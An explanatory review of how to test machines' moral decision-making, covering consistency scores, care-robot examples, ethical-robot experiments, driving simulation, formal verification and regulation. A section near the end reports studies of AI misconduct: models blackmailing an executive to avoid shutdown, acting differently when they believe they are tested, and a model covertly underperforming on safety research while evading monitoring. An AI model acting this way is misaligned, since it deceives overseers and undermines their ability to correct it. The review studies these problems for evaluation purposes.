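Averaging hid most of the disorder. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. The averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. They may also reflect the examples used, because people had rated the physical harms as worse than the disloyal acts at every level of severity. At the highest level, for example, the physical harm is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the disloyal act is an ambassador joking about his own country.

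### Four conditions for a coherent policy

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, combine tests like these into one score. They argue that a system must meet four conditions before anyone can say that it follows a particular set of values:

- Stability means that rewording a case does not change how often the system acts. It scores 1 if the rate is the same for every wording, after a correction for chance.
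- Monotonicity means that the rate does not go back and forth as the stakes rise. Its score is the net change divided by the total movement, also with a correction for chance.
- Decisiveness means that the system does not act like a coin toss. Its score is 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rate at each level of stakes.
- Pareto viability means that the system picks an option when everyone affected prefers it and the relevant authority allows it. Its score is 2c − 1, where c is the share of such cases it gets right.

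In the care-robot table, the rate rises by 90 points overall, but the sizes of its individual changes add up to 120 points (40 + 15 + 30 + 35). Monotonicity before the correction is therefore 90/120, or 0.75. Decisiveness is 0.37.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a score of 0 on any condition makes the overall score 0. The robot that always tells the nurse scores 1 on the first three conditions. But if everyone agrees that it should tell the nurse in half the clear cases and keep quiet in the other half, it gets only half of them right, and its fourth score and overall score are both 0.

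Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents in three scripted situations, with five wordings and five levels of stakes. The agents had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak before a legal review, whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to disclose details of a data policy. Average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data policy, so a model that does well in one situation may do poorly in another. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again when the price reached half the customer's monthly pension.

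The framework allows for disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the data policy, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed its instructions to withhold it, and both scored about 0.8. Claude lost marks because it kept disclosing after the legal team warned that the documents contained errors.

Rewording alone changed how often one model acted by up to 99 percentage points. Each wording was run 100 times, so this cannot be chance. It is the worst case among many, however, and decisive models are especially prone to such shifts. If a decisive model is close to switching between acting and not acting, a small change can move it from almost never acting to almost always acting. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case, so large shifts are common. Still, three scripted situations are too few to support the paper's suggestion that alignment, meaning making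 a system follow chosen human values, cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents.

### Consistent and wrong

A system can pass consistency tests and still make bad decisions. For example, a care robot might alert the nurse only when a patient's chance of ending up in hospital is above 90 per cent. It could ignore names and wording, never switch from alerting the nurse to staying silent as the risk rises, and always give the same answer to the same case. It could also rank privacy, autonomy and health in a fixed order. Yet it would stay silent about a patient with an 80 per cent chance of ending up in hospital. Consistency tests compare a system's answers with each other, so they can miss a badly chosen threshold. Testing for transitivity doesn't solve this problem, because reversing a sensible ranking produces another transitive ranking.

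In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind provided evidence in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model can be consistent without having good judgement. They hoped that rewarding a model for good arguments would improve its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties in each. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical viewpoint. It then compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. The researchers tested the model on other material before and after training.

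| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and about half as sensitive to the order of the options. It was no less sycophantic, and somewhat more willing to accept the user's account of the problem. Its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 4.8).

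Some of these measures are better than others. The model scored its own acceptance of framing, and when a larger model scored the same answers, the figures were 54.3 and 58.6 per cent, so the direction is more trustworthy than the level. Picking the traditional moral of a fable is only loosely related to deciding well about a patient. Siding with whichever party tells the story is also a form of inconsistency. The training fixed the inconsistency caused by the order of the options but not this one, so a tester who checked only the order would have seen an improvement and missed the remaining problem.

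The researchers trained only one small model, once for each of three versions of the method, but the pattern appeared in all three. The study shows that consistency can improve without better judgement. It does not show that training for consistency makes judgement worse, because the researchers rewarded arguments rather than consistency. Libert and colleagues similarly warn against using their own score as a training reward, because a model might raise it by following rigid rules.

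A tester can reduce the problem by adding a few everyday cases on which almost everyone agrees. For example, a robot that keeps quiet when someone has an 80 per cent risk of being hospitalised should fail the test, however consistent its decisions are.

### Testing the same system twice

A setting called temperature partly determines how much a language model's answers vary from run to run. Testers sometimes set it to zero to get repeatable answers, but this can mislead. In a scenario used by Libert and colleagues, where a model can trade illegally on inside information, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53.3 per cent at 0.6. Testers should therefore use the settings the system will have in service and run each case many times.

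The system can also change between tests. Dennis and colleagues note that a company may update a model's weights, safety rules, hidden instructions or tools without changing its name. A robot that a hospital approved in March could be running a different system by June. Rule-based robots can change too, for example if someone edits the list of critical drugs.

Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the date, version and full configuration of every test, including the system prompt, sampling settings and any tools. If the company does not offer a fixed version, testers should store the system's outputs and repeat the test at intervals to measure drift.

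Suppose a care robot is tested on 200 cases. Two runs on the same day differ on 10 of them, and a run three months later differs from the first on 24. The extra 14 suggest that the robot has changed. Its overall score could still be the same, if 12 decisions became right and 12 became wrong. Testers should therefore look at which decisions changed, particularly those about critical drugs. If an automated judge scores the test, it may change too, so testers can have it mark the stored outputs again. If the marks differ from the old ones, at least part of any change in the score comes from the judge.

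### Who decides what is irrelevant?

A clear failure on these tests can refute a claim that a robot ignores patients' names, or that it always applies one ranking of values. But the refutation holds only if the tester is right about what should have stayed the same. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), people reviewed 937 apparent failures on ordinary language tasks and found that about 60 per cent were real. Most of the false alarms came from limitations of the method.

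Moral cases are harder still. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme stories, such as the death of a relative, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. They also concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual". In MORPH-1K's story about the Patel family's dispute over who should care for elderly relatives, one supposedly irrelevant addition is that Anika works as a nurse. That could well matter, because she may be the best qualified to help, or already exhausted by doing the same work all day.

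Two experts checked a sample of 30 altered MORPH-1K stories and almost entirely agreed that the additions were irrelevant. Even if they had found no faulty additions, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of stories with one would be about 95 in 1,000.

Even the name test needs some thought. Changing Margaret to Mark may suggest a different sex, which matters if the drug is dangerous in pregnancy. Changing Margaret to Fatima during Ramadan may lead the robot to guess that the patient is fasting. It should not assume this from her name, but if she says she is fasting, it could reasonably offer the tablet again after sunset. Nurses and patients can make these distinctions better than a programmer can. A few of them could review 50 proposed changes in an afternoon before testing begins, and the tester could then apply the approved ones to thousands of cases. Wrongly approving a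 change could affect thousands of results, so people with different backgrounds should check the list independently.

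## What do robot trials, simulation and formal proof add?

A care robot can give the right answer to a written case about a patient refusing a tablet and still fail in her bedroom, where it has to work out from camera images whether she swallowed, hid or dropped the tablet, and then act in time. Written cases leave out these steps. Researchers have included some of them in tests by building small robots and simulating traffic. They have also used formal proof to check every decision a robot's rules could produce, which test cases alone can rarely do.

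### A robot that keeps others out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, ran one of the first physical experiments. A small wheeled robot, A, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a "hole" 60 centimetres square, which existed only in software. A second robot, H, stood in for a person. H could steer around obstacles but had no information about the hole, so A could keep H out of it by getting in H's way.

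Every half second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves and predicted where both robots would be ten seconds later. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, just fast enough to finish all 30 simulations in that half second. The software then scored each outcome for danger. In the paper's illustration, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

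| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right, and bumps into the person before they reach the hole. The real robot used a smoother version of these scores, which drew it towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any robot in danger.

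When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one H robot headed for the hole, A rescued it in every run, although the paper does not give the number of runs. The researchers then sent two H robots towards the hole at once, in 33 runs. A rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent, which works out as both in 3 runs, only one in 16 runs and neither in 14 runs.

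The two H robots started at equal distances from the hole, so A's scores favoured neither. In the failed run the paper describes, A tried to rescue both and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014) calls this "dithering" in the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*.

A written test would probably have missed the problem. If a case asks which of two people to save, either answer is acceptable, so a robot that switches its answer half a second later still gets full marks. If it switches like that in the arena, it saves nobody. The researchers deliberately added no tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should help to choose it. That is a good reason not to have engineers decide whether children come before adults. But choosing at random would have saved more robots than hesitating did, and few ethicists would object to it.

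The 58 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how often such a robot would succeed elsewhere. Even under identical conditions, the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from 41 to 73 per cent. A's successes also came by chance, when small differences in the robots' starting positions or times made one H robot appear to be in danger first. If the researchers had lined the robots up more precisely, A would probably have done worse.

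A also didn't have to do most of its own perception in the experiment. An overhead tracking system supplied every robot's position, the researchers had already programmed in the arena's layout, and H moved in a nearly straight line. A patient in a bedroom is much harder to track and predict. Winfield and colleagues showed, as they intended, that a robot can sometimes put itself at risk to protect another. Winfield adds that they do not claim the robot is ethical "in any formal sense".

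### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall in a guessing game. One robot stood in for a person, who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other was an assistant that had the correct answer. The assistant used the person's direction of movement to infer which button they were heading for. It could then do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.

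The assistant's software predicted the result of each action and scored it with the formula

q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the person and the wrong button at the end. The value of q is about 0.08 if the person ends up on the wrong button and almost 1 if they end up a metre or more away from it. When the person is heading for the wrong button, doing nothing scores about 0.08 and pointing to the correct button scores almost 1, so the assistant points.

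Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of the program. When the assistant scored its own final position instead of the person's, it became competitive and went to the correct button, blocking the person's way if they were heading there too. When they put a minus sign in front of the person's score, the assistant became aggressive. Pointing to the correct button now scored almost −1 and doing nothing scored −0.08, so the assistant let the person make the mistake. If the person was heading for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one.

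The experiment tested each version of the assistant six times, three with the person starting towards the correct button and three with the person starting towards the wrong one. These eighteen runs are enough to show that a typing error can reverse a working robot's priorities, as Nallur warned, because the claim is only that such a reversal is possible and the formula already implies it.

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethical rules give hackers a small, convenient target, and that this raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars. This conclusion seems too strong. A care robot with no ethical rules could do just as much harm if someone tampered with its list of critical drugs, and leaving out the rules would also stop it from helping anyone.

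The experiment is better evidence for retesting after every update, since changing one character of code could make a robot that passed its last test fail the next. A reversed sign is easy to catch because the altered assistant fails on the first case. But a few such cases would not catch a subtler change, such as a manufacturer making the robot slightly too ready to recommend its own products.

### Simulated traffic

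Researchers can't run a physical trial in which a car might kill a cyclist, so in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp tested a driving planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. For each path the car could take, the planner estimates every road user's risk, which is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The planner then trades off four aims: keeping the total risk low, protecting whoever would be worst off, spreading the risk evenly, and taking account of who is responsible for the danger.

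Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist while a van approaches. The risks below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Path | Cyclist | Van driver | Car's passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Swing wide | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Passing close has the lowest total risk. Swinging wide is best for whoever is worst off, since nobody's risk is above 4. Braking hard spreads the risk most evenly, although everyone would be safer if the car swung wide. The planner's choice therefore depends on how heavily its designers weight each aim. Simulation can show how a set of weights affects cyclists over 2,000 scenarios, but it cannot show that the weights are fair.

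*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Critics said that some of the earlier planner's principles were taken out of context and that the principles can directly conflict, as they do in the table.

The 2026 paper also addresses whose estimate of risk the planner should use. The car's software contains its planned path, but the cyclist can only guess it. A pass that leaves plenty of room may look dangerous to someone who can't tell whether the car will pull back in. The paper's planner can therefore switch between the perspectives of all the road users when it minimizes risk. The estimated risk generally differed between the car's perspective and other people's, and the car drove conservatively when others could not easily predict its actions.

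If a simulation scores a car using the car's own risk estimates, the score partly depends on the judgment being tested. A tester should calculate the risks separately and include the perspective of whoever is most exposed. The same applies to a care robot scored on its own estimate of how much its reports upset patients.

### How far would a car have to drive?

Simulation matters partly because counting deaths on the road would take years to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long it would take. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 3/(1.09/100,000,000), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would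 need about 12.5 years.

A single death during those miles would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A major software update could also make the earlier miles irrelevant, for the reason Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment illustrates.

Moral dilemmas on the road are much rarer than deaths. In most fatal crashes, the driver was speeding, drunk or looking elsewhere, and never faced a choice about whom to put at risk. If one fatal crash in a hundred involved such a choice, which is a generous assumption, there would be one about every 9.2 billion miles. To put a 5 per cent upper bound on how often the car chooses badly, a tester would need 59 of these events without a bad choice. That would take about 540 billion miles, roughly a sixth of all the miles driven in the United States in a year.

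These figures concern choices between lives. A car also distributes small risks every time it overtakes, so even a week of ordinary driving would give many examples of how much room it leaves cyclists. Testers can study this on real roads if they can agree on how much room is enough.

To cover rare cases, testers have to choose the scenarios, and their choice can change which planner fails less often. Suppose planner A fails in 1 per cent of ordinary scenarios and 20 per cent of difficult ones, while planner B fails in 2 per cent and 5 per cent. In a test where half the scenarios are difficult, A fails 10.5 per cent of the time and B 3.5 per cent. On a road where one situation in a thousand is difficult, A fails about 1 per cent of the time and B about 2 per cent.

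Testers could weight the scenarios to match their true frequencies if they knew them, but nobody knows the frequencies of rare situations well. The source of the scenarios can also bias the results. If engineers look for situations that planner A handles badly, then run both planners on them, A will look worse than it is. A collection based on police crash reports will leave out near misses, where a good driver avoided a crash. Simulations include only scenarios that somebody recorded or thought of, so a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle across an unlit road may be missing. Testers should therefore report results for ordinary and difficult scenarios separately and explain where the scenarios came from.

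### Checking every case

In model checking, a program searches every state a model can reach, rather than a sample. The model sets out the states a system can be in and how it moves between them. The program looks for any state that violates a property, which is a statement that should always be true. If it finds one, it reports the sequence of events that led there. If the search finishes without finding one, the property is proved for that model.

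In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used the method on a program that chooses between plans according to a ranked list of ethical concerns. They showed they could prove that the program chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". An earlier conference paper on the same approach, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, has an example small enough to check by hand.

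An unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A plane with people on board is crossing ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has wandered onto the ground to the right. Violating a higher-ranked concern is worse than violating a lower-ranked one.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), hitting the lights (2) | 2 |
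| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) | 3 |
| Continue | Hitting the manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The program prefers the plan whose worst concern has the lowest rank, so it turns left. The property to prove is that whenever it chooses a plan, every other available plan risks something at least as bad. To keep the model small, suppose that the only thing that varies is which of the three plans the route planner offers. There are seven possible combinations. Three of them contain a single plan, so there is nothing to compare. The other four are:

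| Plans offered | Plan chosen | Its worst rank | Worst ranks of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, continue | Left | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Left, right | Left | 2 | 3 |
| Left, continue | Left | 2 | 4 |
| Right, continue | Right | 3 | 4 |

The property is proved because it holds in all seven combinations. This complete search rules out this kind of failure in the model, whereas a robot could complete 300 trials without failing and still have a failure rate of 1 per cent.

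Dennis and colleagues had a computer do the same for a harder scenario, in which another aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one and may appear or disappear at any moment. The search covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property. More recently, *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) applied model checking to models that classify a system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

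### A robot with a proved decision procedure

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, combined proof with physical trials. They used two humanoid robots, one again standing in for a person, and two objects, one designated as dangerous. The ethical robot followed a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which required it, in order of priority, to keep the person from danger, obey orders and protect itself. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them as a moral code.

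In one trial, the person ordered the robot to walk to the dangerous object, and it went. In another, the person gave the same order while walking towards the object themselves. The robot first blocked the person's path, then obeyed. A log that the researchers call an ethical black box recorded the robot's beliefs, the plans it considered, their scores and the rule it used, so an investigator could find out why the robot had disobeyed at first. The paper reports one representative run for each of five such trials, so the trials illustrate the design but give little evidence of how often it works.

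The researchers then checked the part of the program that compares plans. When the program had two plans to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three plans, they gave up after a week because there were too many combinations.

One cause was that the model included impossible cases in which plan 1 was safer than plan 2, plan 2 safer than plan 3, and plan 3 safer than plan 1. Wasson and colleagues looked for the same cycles in language models. In such a case the robot has no best plan and chooses nothing, and the model checker soon found an example. Distances from a dangerous object cannot form a cycle, so the researchers told the checker to leave these cases out. The model then had 1,708,076 states. Each property took between 64 and 76 hours to check, and all of them held.

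The proof therefore depends on an assumption, though a reasonable one here. Bremner and colleagues suggest running a monitor alongside the robot to detect when an assumption stops being true. A care robot could use such a monitor to call a nurse whenever it enters a situation the proof did not cover.

The largest model in the proof also had only three plans, while the rescue trials involved five possible plans. The paper says three are enough because the robot generates three extra plans when the person is in danger, but the original two remain in the comparison. The gap is probably harmless because the program compares plans two at a time, but the search doesn't show this, so it needs a separate argument.

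### How a proved system can still do wrong

The rules themselves may be wrong. The conference paper on the unmanned aircraft contains an accidental example. Its printed program lists the four ranks in reverse, with damage to the unmanned aircraft as the worst outcome and a collision with the manned aircraft as the least bad. The rest of the paper makes clear that this is a misprint. But if the unmanned aircraft used those ranks, turning left or right would each have a worst rank of 4 and continuing would have a worst rank of 1, so it would fly into the manned aircraft. The property would still hold in all seven combinations, because the checker has no information about aircraft or people beyond the ranks someone typed in.

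Bremner and colleagues' paper contains a similar mistake. It introduces a symbol to mean that one plan is better than another, but defines it so that the plan leaving the person closer to danger counts as better. The robots behaved correctly, so the mistake appears to be only in the text. But since two papers on proving that machines behave ethically printed an ordering backwards, people should test a specification on a few obvious cases before proving that a machine follows it.

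Perception can fail too. Suppose the member of staff is standing on the left of the runway and the cameras miss him. The program turns left and hits him. The proof is still valid, because it concerns what the program does given its beliefs, and the program believed that nobody was there. Bremner and colleagues accept that no proof can guarantee that a robot will act well in an unpredictable world, but they write that a proof can establish that the robot acts "for the right reasons". Those reasons are right only in the sense that they follow from the robot's rules and beliefs, so the proof does not establish moral competence if either is mistaken.

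The rules may also be too crude. The aircraft's program checks whether a plan risks violating a concern, but not how likely the violation is. It would turn right and almost certainly hit a person rather than continue with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the plane. Nobody would accept that choice, but the proved procedure ranks it as the "most ethical" one.

Finally, the model may not resemble the world. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models the 2014 hole experiment on a five-by-five grid, because the checker cannot search the endless positions of a real arena. At each step, each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that a person never fell in if the robot believed that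 the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

They also calculated how often each person in the grid would fall. One never did, and the other did 72 per cent of the time. The robot in the grid therefore always kept at least one person safe, while the physical robot saved neither in 14 of its 33 runs. The results differ so much mainly because the robot in the grid could, unrealistically, cross the whole board in one step, so the 72 per cent is exact only for the grid. The same person kept falling in because the robot in the grid moved to the far corner first.

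The researchers then checked the decision procedure without the grid. They gave it four actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as the person falling into the hole or the robot hitting something. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. They proved that the procedure picks an action that lets a person fall only if every other action does too. This result is more useful than the one about the grid because it does not depend on how anyone moves.

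Dennis and colleagues say their procedure, which treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, is too simple for robots in the home, where privacy and reporting compete. This kind of rule therefore handles the care robot's main problem badly. Nallur makes a related objection that model checking suits situations the designers have foreseen. Dennis also points out that the field has no standard set of properties to prove about an ethical system, so each team selects its own.

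For a care robot, the best candidates for formal proof are narrow rules that almost nobody disputes. A team could prove that the robot never records a tablet as taken without evidence from its sensors, or that it never loses track of an unanswered message to the nurse. The team would still need physical trials to show that the sensor evidence is reliable.

### What language models say and what they do

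A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs just ten items long. Developers can instead put a small rule-based program between the model and the world, and prove properties of that program. For instance, the model might write the message to the nurse, while the program ensures that a refusal of a critical drug is always reported. Testers still have to observe how the model behaves in everything the rules don't cover.

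Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra compared the values that language models said they held with the actions they chose, using about 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The two often differed, and the size of the gap varied between models and situations. However, the models only selected written descriptions of actions, so the study compared two kinds of answer. The gap could be larger or smaller for a model that sends real messages.

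In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to real behaviour by giving 16 models control of a company's email in a fictional scenario. In one version, the model could read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him, often acknowledging in their written reasoning that this was unethical. They would have passed a test that only asked whether blackmail is wrong. The blackmail rates are weak evidence about current systems in ordinary work, because the models are now old and the contrived scenario left them few other options. But the study shows that a model can state the right judgement and then act against it.

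The same study found that behaviour varied with whether a model took the situation to be real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The statement may not have caused the difference, since the runs could have differed in other ways. Even so, a tester who saw only the second group would have greatly underestimated how often the model used blackmail in the first.

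The way a task is framed can affect how well a model performs, even when the work is the same. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

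The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The company said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, so the finding is not evidence that models generally behave worse when safety is mentioned. But a task's description can change the result, which is a problem for anyone who introduces a test as a test of ethics. In that case, the model might instead behave better than it would in use.

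Detecting a difference between 10 and 16 per cent with 80 per cent power requires about 490 independent items under each description. A tester who tried 50 medication cases under each would probably miss the difference and might wrongly conclude that framing has no effect.

Testers should also compare judgement and action case by case. Suppose a care robot judges 90 of 100 cases correctly when asked, and acts correctly in 88 of the same 100. The two scores seem almost the same, but if the 10 wrong judgements and the 12 wrong actions are in different cases, the robot's judgement and action conflict in 22 cases. In 12 of those, it answers correctly but acts wrongly, which no written test will detect.

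The most informative test would therefore look to the robot like an ordinary shift. A hospital could replay recorded sensor data from normal days, with a few staged refusals mixed in and no mention of ethics or testing in the instructions. The robot's messages would go to a researcher instead of a nurse. The hospital could then ask the robot separately what it ought to do in the same cases. If its answers are better than its behaviour, the behaviour is the better guide to how it will treat patients.

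## How much testing is enough before deployment?

After testing a care robot on a month of recorded shifts, a hospital still has to decide whether to let the robot work a real shift. More tests would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, and patients would keep missing tablets in the meantime. Whether the evidence is enough depends on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, who can step in, and what would happen without the robot.

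### The cost of being wrong

Even within the single task of dealing with a refused tablet, the robot's possible actions differ greatly in what an error would cost.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone put it right? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient again | Annoyance or a short delay | Yes, she can tell the robot to stop | A few dozen cases and a short trial |
| Tell the nurse | Lost privacy and a busier nurse | Partly, since the nurse can ignore the message but not forget it | Clinicians' judgement and a trial with working nurses |
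| Stay silent about an antibiotic | Serious illness | Only if someone notices in time | Hundreds of clean trials, or a proved rule with tested sensors |
| Tell her daughter | A family quarrel and lost trust | No | The patient's consent, which no test can replace |
| Hide the tablet in her food | Overriding the refusal of someone able to decide for herself | No | None would be enough |

The robot can be less reliable if people catch some of its failures. Suppose a care home will tolerate one undetected missed antibiotic in every 200 refusals. If a nurse counts the tablets every evening and catches nine in ten of the robot's failures, the robot can fail in up to 5 per cent of refusals, and 59 trials without a failure would support that. Without the evening count, it can fail in only 0.5 per cent, which would take about 600 such trials to support. If the nurse comes to trust the robot and skips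 the count, a robot that passed only the 59 trials may no longer be reliable enough.

The alternative to deployment matters too. If 30 per cent of missed antibiotic doses currently go unnoticed, a robot that overlooks 5 per cent would be a large improvement. But there are usually other options besides having no robot. A pillbox that alerts the nurse when its lid stays shut might catch nearly as many missed doses without a camera.

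More testing is worth the delay only if the results could change the decision. If the home would start a supervised trial whether the robot got 92 or 96 per cent of written cases right, testing it on another 500 written cases would waste time. A week spent watching what nurses do with the robot's messages might still change the decision.

### Four views of what is enough

One view is that a machine is ready when it agrees with experts often enough. Anderson and Anderson (2015) come close to this view in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, which proposes an Ethical Turing Test as the way to validate a machine's principles. Medical students similarly qualify by giving answers that examiners accept, but they then work under supervision as new doctors. A percentage of agreement also treats all disagreements alike. If two robots each match a panel of experts on 95 cases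 out of 100, but one differs over five painkillers and the other over five antibiotics, the second is far more dangerous.

Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. They illustrate their approach with EthEl, an imagined robot in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medication later. EthEl accepts this, because at that point the drug would only make him more comfortable. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the drug. When he ignores the robot, it explains the problem, gets no answer and tells a nurse.

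Few ethicists would object to any of that, but they might disagree about how much pain justifies telling the nurse. The robot can't avoid the question by abstaining, because staying silent is one of the disputed options. The restriction therefore needs a default that both sides can accept, such as asking residents when they move in what they want the nurse to know.

Anderson and Anderson designed GenEth to identify which kind of disagreement is involved in a case. Ethicists may see different moral features in it, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. The kind of disagreement matters because it affects who should help resolve it. A pharmacist can help settle how much harm a missed dose does, but the resident should have most of the say in how much weight to give their privacy.

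Other researchers, such as Ramanayake and Nallur, care most about how deliberately people design a machine's behaviour. A good design process can reveal problems that a test would miss, such as a group of patients whom nobody consulted. It also makes a named person responsible for mistakes. But a company can consult everyone and document everything, and still build a robot that mistakes a hidden tablet for a swallowed one.

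The last view is that some decisions should stay with people however well a machine performs in tests. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One argument for such a ban is that nobody can test a weapon in every situation it might encounter, though better test methods could weaken this argument. The other arguments do not depend on error rates. If a person whose life is at stake is owed a decision by someone who understands what killing means and will answer for it, then even a weapon with a perfect record is unacceptable.

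Refusing to delegate a task to a machine also harms people if humans do it worse. This is a strong argument for delegating permissible tasks, such as noticing a missed antibiotic, but it doesn't justify delegating an act that is itself wrong. If a patient is able to decide for herself and has refused her tablets, a robot that hides them in her food more skilfully than a nurse is no improvement.

A care home should therefore decide which decisions it will never delegate before it looks at any scores. For the rest, the consensus rule is a sensible guide to where to start. Agreement with experts is useful evidence, but neither it nor a careful design process is sufficient.

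### What current rules require

None of the main standards and laws sets a pass mark for moral decisions. IEEE 7000 comes from an international association of engineers, ISO 39003 from the International Organization for Standardization, and UL 4600 from a US safety-standards body. These three standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. Directive 3000.09 binds the US military, and the AI Act is European Union law.

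| Instrument | Main content | Evidence about ethical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | A process for finding out which values matter to the people affected, ranking them and turning them into design requirements | No set test or score |
| ISO 39003 (2023) | Ethical matters for designers of fully self-driving vehicles to consider | None, since it is guidance and sets no requirements for outcomes |
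| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | A safety case for a driverless vehicle or similar product, with independent assessment and monitoring in use | Evidence about safety, but not about other ethical aspects of behaviour |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and senior review of some of them before development and again before use | Partly, through tests of whether a weapon stays within its commander's intent |
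| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after sale | Partly, because the risks include those to fundamental rights |

IEEE 7000 would help the care robot's makers discover that residents want it to stay out of the bathroom, and turn that wish into a requirement. It does not specify how many trials are needed to check that the robot does stay out. UL 4600 is much stricter about evidence, but a car could satisfy it while consistently giving cyclists less room than other road users, as long as its makers could show that the distance was safe.

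Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring evidence about moral choices. It requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt, and completes its task within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask its operator. Attacking outside those limits would be a moral failure as well as a malfunction. The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but gives no scale for deciding what is appropriate. DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme is meant to give military testers a common language for describing how ethically difficult a scenario is, which suggests that they do not yet have one.

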